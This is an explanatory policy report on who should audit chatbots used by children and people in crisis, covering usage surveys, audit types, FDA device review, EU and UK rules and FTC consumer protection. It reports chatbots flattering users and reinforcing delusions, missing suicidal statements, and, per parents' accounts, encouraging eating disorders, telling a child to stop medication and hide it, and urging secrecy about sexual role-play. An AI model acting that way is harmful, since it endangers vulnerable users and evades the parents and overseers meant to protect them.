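# Who Should Audit Chatbots Used by Vulnerable People, and How

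## The chatbots, the people at risk and what an audit is

A chatbot is a program that converses with its user in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which compose a reply by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. People use them for homework, searches and office work, and a fair number also tell them about loneliness, panic or thoughts of suicide. Some of these users are children, and some are ill. Regulators, courts, legislators and researchers disagree about who should check how chatbots answer these users and what a proper check would involve.

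### Three kinds of product

A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a chatbot for many tasks. A companion chatbot can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Users of Replika, for example, shape a character's looks and personality and come back to it as a friend or partner. A therapy chatbot offers mental health support or treatment, whether or not a regulator has reviewed it. One example is Wysa, an app that takes people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. A chatbot's operator is the company that makes it available to the public.

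These labels describe what the maker offers, but people use the products in other ways too. In a May 2026 poll of American adults who use AI models for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters (Elon University, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). The pollsters recruited people who already used assistants like ChatGPT, which skews the result, but the gap is very wide.

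Assistants and companion apps have also grown more alike. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill on children and companion chatbots, notes that many assistants write in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has advertised ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend". Companion apps offer characters that play a mentor or therapist.

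Therapy chatbots are no easier to identify. Tens of thousands of apps offer to monitor or support mental health, most of them as "wellness" products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) acknowledges that users may not know the difference between such an app and an authorised medical device. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. Users therefore cannot tell from an app's promise of therapy whether a regulator has reviewed it.

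### How many people confide in them

Published American estimates run from 4% to 72%. Age explains some of the spread, but the wording of the question probably explains more.

The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's safety online. Its *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reported that nearly three in four teenagers had used AI companions. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out that the definition of a companion was loose enough to include ChatGPT.

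Narrower questions give smaller and more useful numbers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. A few weeks later, the survey reported in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) asked people aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought a chatbot's advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. It found that 19.2% had, up from 13.1% a year before and close to the share who had seen a counsellor. RAND's older age range and lower threshold (feeling stressed was enough) may explain much of the difference from Pew's 12%. RAND also found that 63% of these users had told nobody, which matters more for oversight than the share who use chatbots this way.

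Younger children also discuss feelings or personal problems with AI. In March 2026, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 said they had done so, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Since 86% of the age group used AI, that is nearly a third of all children aged 9 to 17.

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 10% of American adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the shares are 20% and 7% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 16% had used chatbots for mental health information or advice, which includes looking up symptoms, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with one as they might with a companion. Elon University's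 figure of 27% of adult internet users also includes people who chat with an AI for amusement.

Some survey results are hard to reconcile. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* reports that 15% of American adults aged 18 to 30 who are dating, engaged or married regularly use chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. That is about twice the share of under-30s who told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship at all. Either some users do not think of simulated romance as companionship, or one of the samples is unusual. A cautious reading of the surveys together is that about one in ten American adults, and between one in eight and one in three teenagers, have gone to a chatbot for emotional support.

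### Who is at risk, and how a conversation goes wrong

A vulnerable user is one whose age, illness or crisis makes a harmful reply more likely or more damaging. Such people seem to be over-represented among those who turn to chatbots for mental health support. Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI use it for this, as do almost half of those in severe psychological distress (Gawel, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, 2026). KFF found that uninsured adults were twice as likely as insured ones to ask an AI about their mental health. The heaviest young users include victims of bullying and of violence at home (MindSite News, *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, 2026).

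In a JED Foundation survey, schoolchildren who use AI when distressed reported more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, but nobody has established which way the causation runs. Kayla Anderson, whose team ran the survey, said in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that troubled students may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, said in the same story that preliminary data suggest an effect in both directions. The case for checking chatbots holds either way, because the people having these conversations are the ones a bad reply could hurt most.

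When a person is in suicidal crisis, the most common worry is that the chatbot will miss the crisis. People hint, joke, or ask a practical question whose meaning depends on what they wrote an hour earlier, and a chatbot can answer the question accurately and still fail them. One respondent in an Elon University poll described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action", which is both the appeal and the danger. A chatbot can also make the crisis worse. The complaint over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT did so.

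Chatbots can fail people with psychosis or mania in a different way, by agreeing with them. Psychiatrists have described dozens of patients who developed or showed delusions after long exchanges with chatbots, often about scientific breakthroughs, government conspiracies or messages from the dead. They do not say that chatbots cause psychosis, and there is no formal diagnosis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes British researchers on a possible mechanism. The chatbot's reply reinforces the belief, the user writes back with more conviction, and the next reply builds on that, until the user is in an "echo chamber of one".

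A chatbot may encourage a young person's self-harm or eating disorder. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies with a sample of parents' reports. Parents said that some chatbots had encouraged eating disorders, and that one had told a child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. The letter also describes chatbots with adult personas drawing children into sexual role-play and telling them to keep it secret. These parents' accounts don't show how common such behaviour is. Age limits offer little protection. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Operators also can't rely on complaints to reveal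 problems. Among children who use chatbots, 17% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had shown or told them something unsuitable, and only a third of those children had mentioned it to a trusted adult.

Dependence develops more slowly and is harder to spot in any single reply. In the same survey, 54% of children who use AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it rarely or never, and 42% of the daily users said a month without it would be hard. In an Elon University poll, 6% of adults who use AI socially said their chatbot sometimes discourages them from talking with other people.

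### Why long chats, memory and sycophancy make things worse

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe. It arises late in training, when developers adjust a model according to human ratings, because people rate agreeable answers highly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2026 study by Stanford computer scientists in which AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct by the user 49% more often than human respondents did. A single sycophantic exchange left participants more certain that they were right, less willing to repair a quarrel and more eager to use the model again. That eagerness gives operators a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

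Long chats make this worse. A language model composes each reply from the preceding text, and two hours into a chat, most of that text is the chat itself. If the user has spent that time building a theory that the neighbours are spies, a reply that fits the theory becomes a natural continuation. Memory, meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones, then carries the theory into the next day's chat, when a fresh start might have stopped the chatbot from reinforcing it.

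The June 2026 text of a California bill addressed both features. It set a default limit of one hour on a child's conversation and required operators to delete a child's chats within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. The deletion rule would also destroy records that an investigator might want.

### What an audit is

An audit checks a product or its operator against stated criteria and reports a judgement. A journalist who provokes a chatbot and publishes its worst replies has learned something, but this is not an audit if there were no criteria to judge the replies against.

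Audits differ in who does the checking. In a first-party audit, the operator checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer checks its supplier, as a school district might before it licenses an assistant for its pupils. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither the operator nor its customer. Second-party audits can do little for most consumer chatbots, because the customer is often a teenager with a free account. Third-party audits are not always independent, since the auditor may be a regulator or a university laboratory, but may also be a firm that the operator picked and pays.

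Audits also differ in what they examine: the operator's procedures, the chatbot's behaviour, or what happens to users. An invented case shows how much these differ. Maya, who is 15, opens a general-purpose assistant one evening for help with a history essay. The conversation drifts to a falling-out with her friends. After three hours and 140 messages, she writes that everyone would be better off without her. The assistant expresses sympathy about her friends and offers to finish the essay.

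An auditor of procedures would ask for documents and for proof that staff follow them. The auditor would check whether the operator has a written protocol for suicidal statements, and whether its software scans for them and flagged Maya's. The auditor would also check whether the operator had worked out that she was a minor, and whether anyone would have told her parents.

An auditor of behaviour would test the chatbot without involving Maya. The auditor would create a simulated user who resembles her, run the conversation a few hundred times, and count how often the chatbot recognises the danger and refers the user to a crisis line. Clinicians would first have to define a good reply. The remark's position in the conversation also matters, because a chatbot that responds properly at the third message may not do so at the 140th, and single-message tests would not reveal that.

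To audit outcomes, someone has to find out what Maya did next. She may have told her mother, gone to sleep, or hurt herself. Even then, they canntell from one case whether the reply changed anything. They would need to follow many users like her over weeks, including a comparison group who got a different reply or none.

An operator can do well on one of these and badly on another. Its written protocol may be excellent but fail to trigger late in a chat. The chatbot may give the recommended answer, with a hotline number, and Maya may still feel dismissed. Auditors also differ in what they can see. The operator's own staff can open Maya's chat log. A school district could demand records if its contract allowed it. A university laboratory with an ordinary account can only imitate the conversation and hope the imitation is close.

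### Five answers and four questions

The main proposals for who should do this work are as follows.

- Medical device regulators should review the evidence for chatbots that treat mental illness before they go on sale, and monitor them afterwards.
- Consumer protection and licensing authorities should act against operators that deceive or endanger users, or that pass off a chatbot as a licensed therapist.
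- Courts should do the checking through lawsuits, in which injured families can force operators to hand over records and pay for harm.
- Legislatures should require operators to undergo regular audits by independent auditors.
- Operators should volunteer for audits, and outside researchers and advocacy groups should test chatbots whether or not anyone invites them.

Many people hold more than one of these views. The disagreements are about four questions. What evidence can an auditor get, given that the most informative records are on the operator's servers? Do tests of a chatbot predict harm to the people who use it? Who should choose the auditor, pay it and check its work? Which chatbots need an audit, and how often, given that an operator can change its product overnight?

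## The case for medical device regulators

A medical device regulator can demand clinical evidence before a product goes on sale, require reports of harm afterwards, and take the product off the market. No other candidate for checking chatbots has all three powers. Courts mostly act after the harm, and an outside tester can publish an alarming report about a chatbot but can't take the chatbot off the market.

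A regulator also puts the burden of proof on the company. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) quotes John Torous, a psychiatrist who advised the FDA on therapy chatbots in November 2025. Torous wanted to assume the worst and "let the chatbots prove that they don't lead to those outcomes".

Medical device law has rules on quality systems, which cover a company's procedures, on software testing, which covers a product's behaviour, and on clinical trials, which cover outcomes. The trials are the main advantage, because they give regulators an established way to make a company measure outcomes before launch. Whether a regulator can require this for a given chatbot depends largely on how the maker describes the product.

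### When an app becomes a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The maker's intended use therefore decides most cases. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), officials can infer intended use from the maker's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it. A disclaimer in the small print counts as evidence of intended use but doesn't determine it on its own.

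Much health software still escapes review. In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a medical device to exclude software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some devices that it considers low-risk, a practice called enforcement discretion. One example is an app that offers diagnosed patients a "skill of the day" when their anxiety rises. The agency concentrates on apps that provide therapy for specific psychiatric disorders, according to Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025).

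The exception that matters most for chatbots is the general wellness policy, which the FDA revised on 6 January 2026. *General Wellness* (2026) covers a product if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it presents a low risk to users and others. The agency won't examine such a product to see whether it is a device. If it is one, the agency won't enforce the rules on premarket review, quality systems or harm reports. The policy is guidance, so it binds neither the companies nor the FDA.

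The revision changed little for chatbots. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) describes the revision's main effect as more freedom for wearables that estimate measures like blood pressure, while the two conditions stayed the same. A maker may claim that its app helps people relax, manage stress or raise their self-esteem, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder or anorexia. Some claims may still mention illness. For example, a maker can advertise software that tracks sleep, work and exercise and that, "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety".

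The FDA's test for low risk suits chatbots poorly. It consists of three questions: whether the product pierces the skin or mucous membranes, whether it is an implant, and whether it involves a technology that may endanger people without specific controls. The FDA's examples of products that fail are all physical, such as sunlamps, lasers and devices that stimulate the brain electrically. A chatbot that feeds a user's delusions could arguably fail on the third question, but a company looking for guidance on that point would find only harms such as burns and infections.

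### One app, described in two ways

Suppose a startup builds Lantern, a chatbot that uses a large language model to guide people through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises. The founders can't decide whether to advertise that it "treats depression" or "supports your wellbeing".

If they choose "treats depression", Lantern is a device, and the FDA must decide how strictly to control it. Class I holds the lowest-risk devices, most of which go on sale without premarket review. Class II holds moderate-risk devices, which often must meet special controls, or requirements written for one type of device. Class III holds the highest-risk devices. Devices can then reach the market by three routes.

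The most common route for low- and moderate-risk devices is the 510(k) notification, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The makers of Rejoyn, a six-week programme of exercises and lessons for people with major depression, needed only to show this equivalence, Cheng reported for CNN. The FDA cleared Rejoyn for adults aged 22 and over who take antidepressants and are under a clinician's care. Lantern's founders could name Rejoyn as their comparison, but they would struggle to argue that a chatbot that writes new replies for every patient is equivalent to a fixed set of lessons.

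They would more likely need a De Novo request, the route for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk device with nothing comparable on the market. The FDA would then write special controls for therapy chatbots, and later competitors could use Lantern as their comparison under 510(k). For existing therapy apps without AI, the controls include software validation, hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials. If the agency judged the risk to be high, Lantern would need premarket approval, which requires a company to show that its device is safe and effective without relying on an earlier product.

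The founders could also submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes they expect to make, the limits on those changes and how they will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the founders can make the listed changes without a new application. After launch, they would have to report certain injuries and product problems to the agency. Patients and clinicians may also send reports, but the law doesn't require them to.

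If the founders choose "supports your wellbeing", they can skip all of this and start selling Lantern immediately. The code may be identical, and people with depression may download it for the same reasons. The FDA would probably hear of a suicide only if a relative, a doctor or a journalist reported it.

The agency could still consider more than the slogan, because design is evidence of intended use. In the new passage on wearables, the FDA wrote that treatment guidance or references to specific diseases in a product's interface or functions disqualify it as a wellness product. By the same reasoning, Lantern would risk disqualification if it answered "my doctor says I have depression" with a course of therapy for depression. But an official would have to test the app to find out, since nobody has to submit a wellness app for inspection.

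### What the FDA asked its advisers

On 6 November 2025 the FDA presented an app much like Lantern to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice doesn't bind the agency. *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the FDA's transcript, records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by excluding "broadly available generative AI platforms", so the members were to discuss only devices intended for mental illness. That left out ChatGPT, which most people in the Elon University poll had used.

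The agency's scenario concerned an adult with major depression who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try an app. A doctor prescribes a chatbot that imitates a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The FDA asked about the benefits and risks, the evidence a maker should provide before launch, the monitoring afterwards and the label. In one variation, people with a diagnosis could buy the app without a prescription. In another, the app diagnosed and treated depression with no clinician involved, and in a third it did so for several conditions related to sadness. Finally, the agency asked what would change if the patients were 21 or younger.

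Committee members saw benefits in the prescription version, such as shorter waits and help for people in places with few therapists. In their advice on premarket evidence, reported in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they asked for a tougher comparison than a waiting list and for participants who resemble real patients, with as few people excluded as possible. They also wanted makers to measure daily functioning as well as scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, and to count how often the chatbot misses a dangerous situation. That count matters a great deal for vulnerable users, because an improvement in the average score could hide a few missed crises.

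The members wanted makers to keep watching after launch for declining performance, excessive use and a gradual spread into purposes that nobody had reviewed. They also wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report harm. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that the prescriber should be able to get information about the patient's use of the app.

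Almost every answer mentioned clinician oversight. Before prescribing, a clinician should examine the patient for other causes of the symptoms, such as drug use or a metabolic illness, and agree on a plan in case things get worse. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist on the panel, told the meeting that a first stage with human oversight was almost certainly necessary before patients used such chatbots by themselves. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, wanted regular feedback on how patients were doing, as he would from any therapist he referred them to.

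The members grew more worried with each variation. They would consider sale without a prescription only for mild depression, and Craven reports they wanted randomised trials run independently of the developer. Dorsey asked for years of safety data from thousands of people. The members didn't believe current systems could, on their own, reliably diagnose depression or detect suicidal intent, so they thought the versions without a clinician were far riskier. On children, Bhatt told the meeting, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." The members eventually asked for large paediatric trials, designs for each age group and continuous supervision by clinicians.

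### What the agency has done since

The FDA has not authorised a generative AI device for mental health. Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the agency's list in September 2026 and found none of this kind. The count comes from *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page from the maker of a wellbeing app. The agency still clears conventional software. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as lack of motivation.

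The FDA has not issued guidance on therapy chatbots. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers all medical devices that use generative AI and stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency would rate risk on two scales: how far the software goes from giving information towards acting on its own, and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A chatbot that explains what therapy is would rank low on the first scale, and one that conducts therapy would rank high. Makers of riskier products would have to provide more evidence.

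The paper does not settle which chatbots count as devices. Its most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Comments closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds. Formal guidance could be months or years away. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

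The FDA is testing this trade-off in practice. Under its TEMPO pilot, makers can offer unauthorised devices for certain chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety, while they collect data for a later application. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the makers work with providers in a new Medicare payment scheme. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company may also ask the agency not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, which is a large concession when the patients are depressed and the evidence is incomplete.

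MedTech Dive reported that two of the first four participants are mental health companies. Limbic, from London, offers Unpacked, which uses an AI voice to conduct cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. SonderMind offers an app to use alongside therapy or medication. People with suicidal thoughts or psychosis may not use either product, and SonderMind also excludes people with mania or post-traumatic stress disorder. These exclusions make sense for an experiment, but they mean that the people in most danger from a bad reply can't use the supervised chatbots, though they can still use ordinary ones.

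### What the evidence can look like

Therabot is the best example of the evidence a regulator could require. Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth first trained models on support forum posts and psychotherapy transcripts, but the replies were unsafe or useless. The team then wrote its own training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy and had experts review them.

Therabot's developers tested it in a randomised trial published in March 2025. The 210 adult participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating concerns. All three improvements were larger than in the waiting-list group.

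These results are impressive, but a reviewer who followed the committee's advice would ask for another trial, because people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment. The FDA noted in its executive summary that many patients in behavioural studies improve on a placebo, so it usually expects a sham treatment that matches the real one in everything except the therapy. For a chatbot trial, the sham could be an equally friendly chatbot that discusses films. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 51% came from the therapy and how much from attention and hope.

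Staff supervision also makes the result harder to interpret. Jacobson told the committee that software flagged possible crises, and that his team read every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. This was the right way to protect participants, but it meant the trial tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians. Its safety record may not carry over to a product that millions use unsupervised. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the same meeting that no high-quality evidence yet showed that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. That seems too dismissive of a randomised trial, though it fairly describes unsupervised use.

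*Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes a study of Limbic's software, which screens what goes into and comes out of a language model. In the study, 227 people each had one live session with a human therapist, a plain language model, or the same model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' competence, against 3.2 for the plain models, and also scored higher than the human therapists. But the participants were volunteers who had reported no risk of harming themselves, and high ratings for transcripts don't prove that patients get better.

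A less prominent result from the same research is more relevant to vulnerable users. Limbic's detector for messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or abuse had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of risky messages that the detector catches) in the formula 2PR/(P + R). If the two were equal, the detector would miss about three in ten risky messages, and about three in ten of its alarms would be false. The test data also seem to include messages that the developers used for tuning, so performance on new conversations could be worse. A score this low is a reason to have clinicians who review sessions and can take over, as Limbic does. Operators of wellness apps do not have to calculate or publish such a score.

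### Britain and the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also treats software as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a wellness label can keep a chatbot outside device regulation much as it can in the United States. The EU is stricter about products that do count as devices. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment goes into at least class IIa, and a notified body must assess devices in that class or higher before sale. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved for this work. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

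The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need such an assessment, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2027. Under amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, the date moves to August 2028.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health products in February 2025. Under the guidance, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it for and how much the software does. A digital leaflet about depression isn't a device, but software that tailors treatment to the patient probably is. The second criterion suits chatbots well, since even a simple one does much more than a leaflet. But Britain's risk classes are older and looser than the EU's, and many software makers can place their product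 in the lowest class and declare its compliance themselves. Since June 2025, makers of devices on sale in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor them and report serious incidents.

### Products that disclaim treatment

The obvious objection is that companies can avoid device regulation by describing their products carefully. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA's committee that the line between wellness tools and mental health devices is flawed because users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Under the wellness policy, an app's status depends on what the maker intends when it sells the app, but the user's condition may be quite different later. Stricter FDA rules for apps sold as depression treatments also give companies more reason to market them as wellness tools.

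Defenders of the device route reply that the agency already has the power to act because it can infer intended use from a product's design. Sneha Dave, who leads the patient group Generation Patient, urged it to regulate companion chatbots as medical devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the support app Ash, argued instead that well-designed wellness chatbots are low-risk, that existing policy already addresses the main dangers and that new rules could be too prescriptive.

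The reply works for apps like Lantern, which deliver a recognisable therapy under a softer name. The FDA could classify a few of them as devices, and the makers of the others would take notice. The reply works much less well for companion chatbots, and hardly at all for general-purpose assistants, whose makers can truthfully point to many other uses. Clinicians' groups asked the FDA to define "therapy" and to set uniform national rules before the states produced a patchwork, according to *Paranoid Android*, the law firm AGG's review of all 116 submissions to the committee. The agency has done neither, and some states have gone ahead with laws that restrict AI therapy.

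### Delay and cost

Woebot is the usual example of the drawbacks of premarket review. It was one of the first therapy chatbots, relied mainly on replies that people had written in advance, and had reached about 1.5 million users. The company closed the app at the end of June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also said the agency hadn't worked out how to handle the newer language models she wanted to use. A company that had tried to follow the rules left the market while unreviewed chatbots kept growing. Supporters of premarket review have to account for the people who turn to something worse while they wait for a reviewed product.

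Other companies have the same complaint. Jeffrey Cooper, who runs the small software firm CooperSoft, asked the committee for lower fees and clearer requirements. An interviewee in Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026) described the clearance process as "just not built for software" and saw TEMPO as a middle way between full review and the app store. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment.

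But Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen thinks the FDA already asks for too little, and reminded the committee that the agency had cleared digital devices on limited evidence. Zuckerman considered the 510(k) route unsuitable for these products and wanted randomised trials for all of them. Both sides have a point, because the present system is expensive for companies that enter it and free for those that stay out. TEMPO reduces the expense, but only for the ten or so firms the FDA expects to choose in each group of conditions. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so TEMPO doesn't help a 15-year-old.

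### Models that change

A device review examines one version of a product, but chatbots change constantly. Often the company that sells the chatbot doesn't control these changes, because it rents the underlying language model from a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which updates and retires models on its own schedule. Zuckerman told the committee that evaluating such systems was close to impossible, especially for an agency with too few staff.

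Tests are harder to repeat for a chatbot than for software that reads X-rays. A company can run a new version of the X-ray software on the old images and compare the answers. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply, so an old transcript is of little use once the replies change. Innolitics expects that a major update may require new conversations with real people, at considerable expense.

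The change plan, the FDA's main answer, suits changes that a company can foresee, such as new exercises or a better crisis detector, but not a supplier's unannounced updates. In its August paper, the agency asked how makers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. It also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. Limbic addressed the problem in its study by running its software with four different language models. The models varied in quality on their own but performed about equally well inside the software. This is decent evidence that a maker can design a therapy chatbot to keep working well when its model changes, at least in single sessions with people who aren't in crisis.

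Jacobson proposed that developers test continuously and that the FDA audit how they do it. This is probably the only arrangement the agency could staff, but it relies heavily on the companies' own results. Leo Anthony Celi and Almog Hilel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked the FDA to make companies open a technical interface through which outsiders could simulate crises and test each version of a chatbot. The two proposals are compatible, and outside testing would make Jacobson's easier to trust.

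Abrams raised a different worry about authorising a product that keeps changing. He warned that once the FDA has approved an autonomous chatbot, its maker may use that decision as a defence when someone is hurt, and the injured person may find it harder to get redress.

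## The case for consumer protection and licensing authorities

Consumer protection law covers a chatbot whether its maker calls it a therapist, a friend or a homework helper. In the United States, the main enforcers are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general, who enforce similar state laws. They can investigate a product without first showing that it is a medical device. They can also order an operator to hand over internal records, including the results of its own safety tests, and sue if those records contradict the operator's public claims.

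This partly fixes the main weakness of device regulation. The makers of Lantern, the invented therapy app, could escape FDA review by advertising that it "supports your wellbeing", but a consumer protection authority can investigate whether the app is as safe and useful as that slogan implies. General-purpose assistants and companion chatbots hardly fit device law, but they are ordinary consumer products under consumer protection law. In 2025 the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, investigated Meta and Character.AI over deceptive AI-generated mental health services for children, according to a headline in *AG Chronicles* (2025). Paxton didn't need to decide whether either company was selling a medical device.

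Licensing authorities have a narrower power that suits therapy chatbots well. States decide who may practise as a psychologist, counsellor or doctor, and they can punish anyone who practises without a licence or pretends to hold one.

### What an authority has to prove

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices, and most state laws use similar words. Under a policy the FTC has followed since 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. When a company aims its message at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that the deception hurt anyone.

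Suppose Lantern's website tells parents that the app "knows when your child is in crisis". Investigators order the company to produce its test results and find that the app missed three in ten messages about suicide. They would have to show that a reasonable parent would expect better from that claim, and that the claim could influence whether the parent allows the app. They wouldn't need a clinical trial, or proof of why a particular child came to harm.

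In 2024 the FTC used similar reasoning against DoNotPay, an AI company that advertised a "robot lawyer". It accused the company of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay settled for $193,000. A company that advertised a robot therapist without clinical evidence could face the same charge.

The FTC can bring an unfairness case even if the company promised nothing. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. In the invented case of Maya, a 15-year-old, the assistant offered to finish her essay after she wrote that everyone would be better off without her. Self-harm is a substantial injury, and few 15-year-olds would know that a chatbot's safeguards may weaken late in a conversation. The third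 requirement is harder to meet, because the operator could point to millions of people who get homework help and comfort from the same assistant. The FTC would probably define the practice narrowly, as the failure to check for danger in long chats, so that the benefits of the whole product didn't count in the operator's favour.

Dependence would make a weaker case than self-harm. Under FTC policy, emotional harm alone doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair, so a teenager feeling unable to stop talking to a companion chatbot may not be enough without another injury, such as money spent.

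The two tests also give companies a reason to promise less, because deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness. An operator that publishes nothing about children's safety gives investigators fewer claims to check, even if its chatbot is worse than that of a competitor that promises more. Authorities can still turn to the unfairness test, but then they need evidence of injury, which brings them closer to the questions a device regulator would ask.

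The FTC's penalties are also limited, because it usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It can obtain an order that sets rules for the company's future behavior, sometimes with an outside assessor to check compliance. It can seek fines if the company breaks that order or a specific rule, such as the one on children's online privacy.

### The FTC's questions to seven companies

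In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. All three commissioners voted to issue the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency carry out broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. The companies must answer, but the orders don't allege any wrongdoing.

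The FTC's questions cover most of what an auditor of procedures would want to know. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, what they tell users and parents about risks, how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations. It also asked how they look for negative effects before and after launch, and how they reduce them. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the request as granular, down to the range of characters on offer and the companies' internal governance.

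No outside tester can get answers like these. But the answers are the companies' own accounts, and the FTC isn't testing the chatbots itself. An operator that has never measured how its product affects depressed teenagers has little to tell the FTC about those effects.

Such studies are also slow. DLA Piper pointed out that FTC staff often need years to collect the information, write a report and get approval to publish it. More than a year after the orders, the FTC doesn't appear to have published a report.

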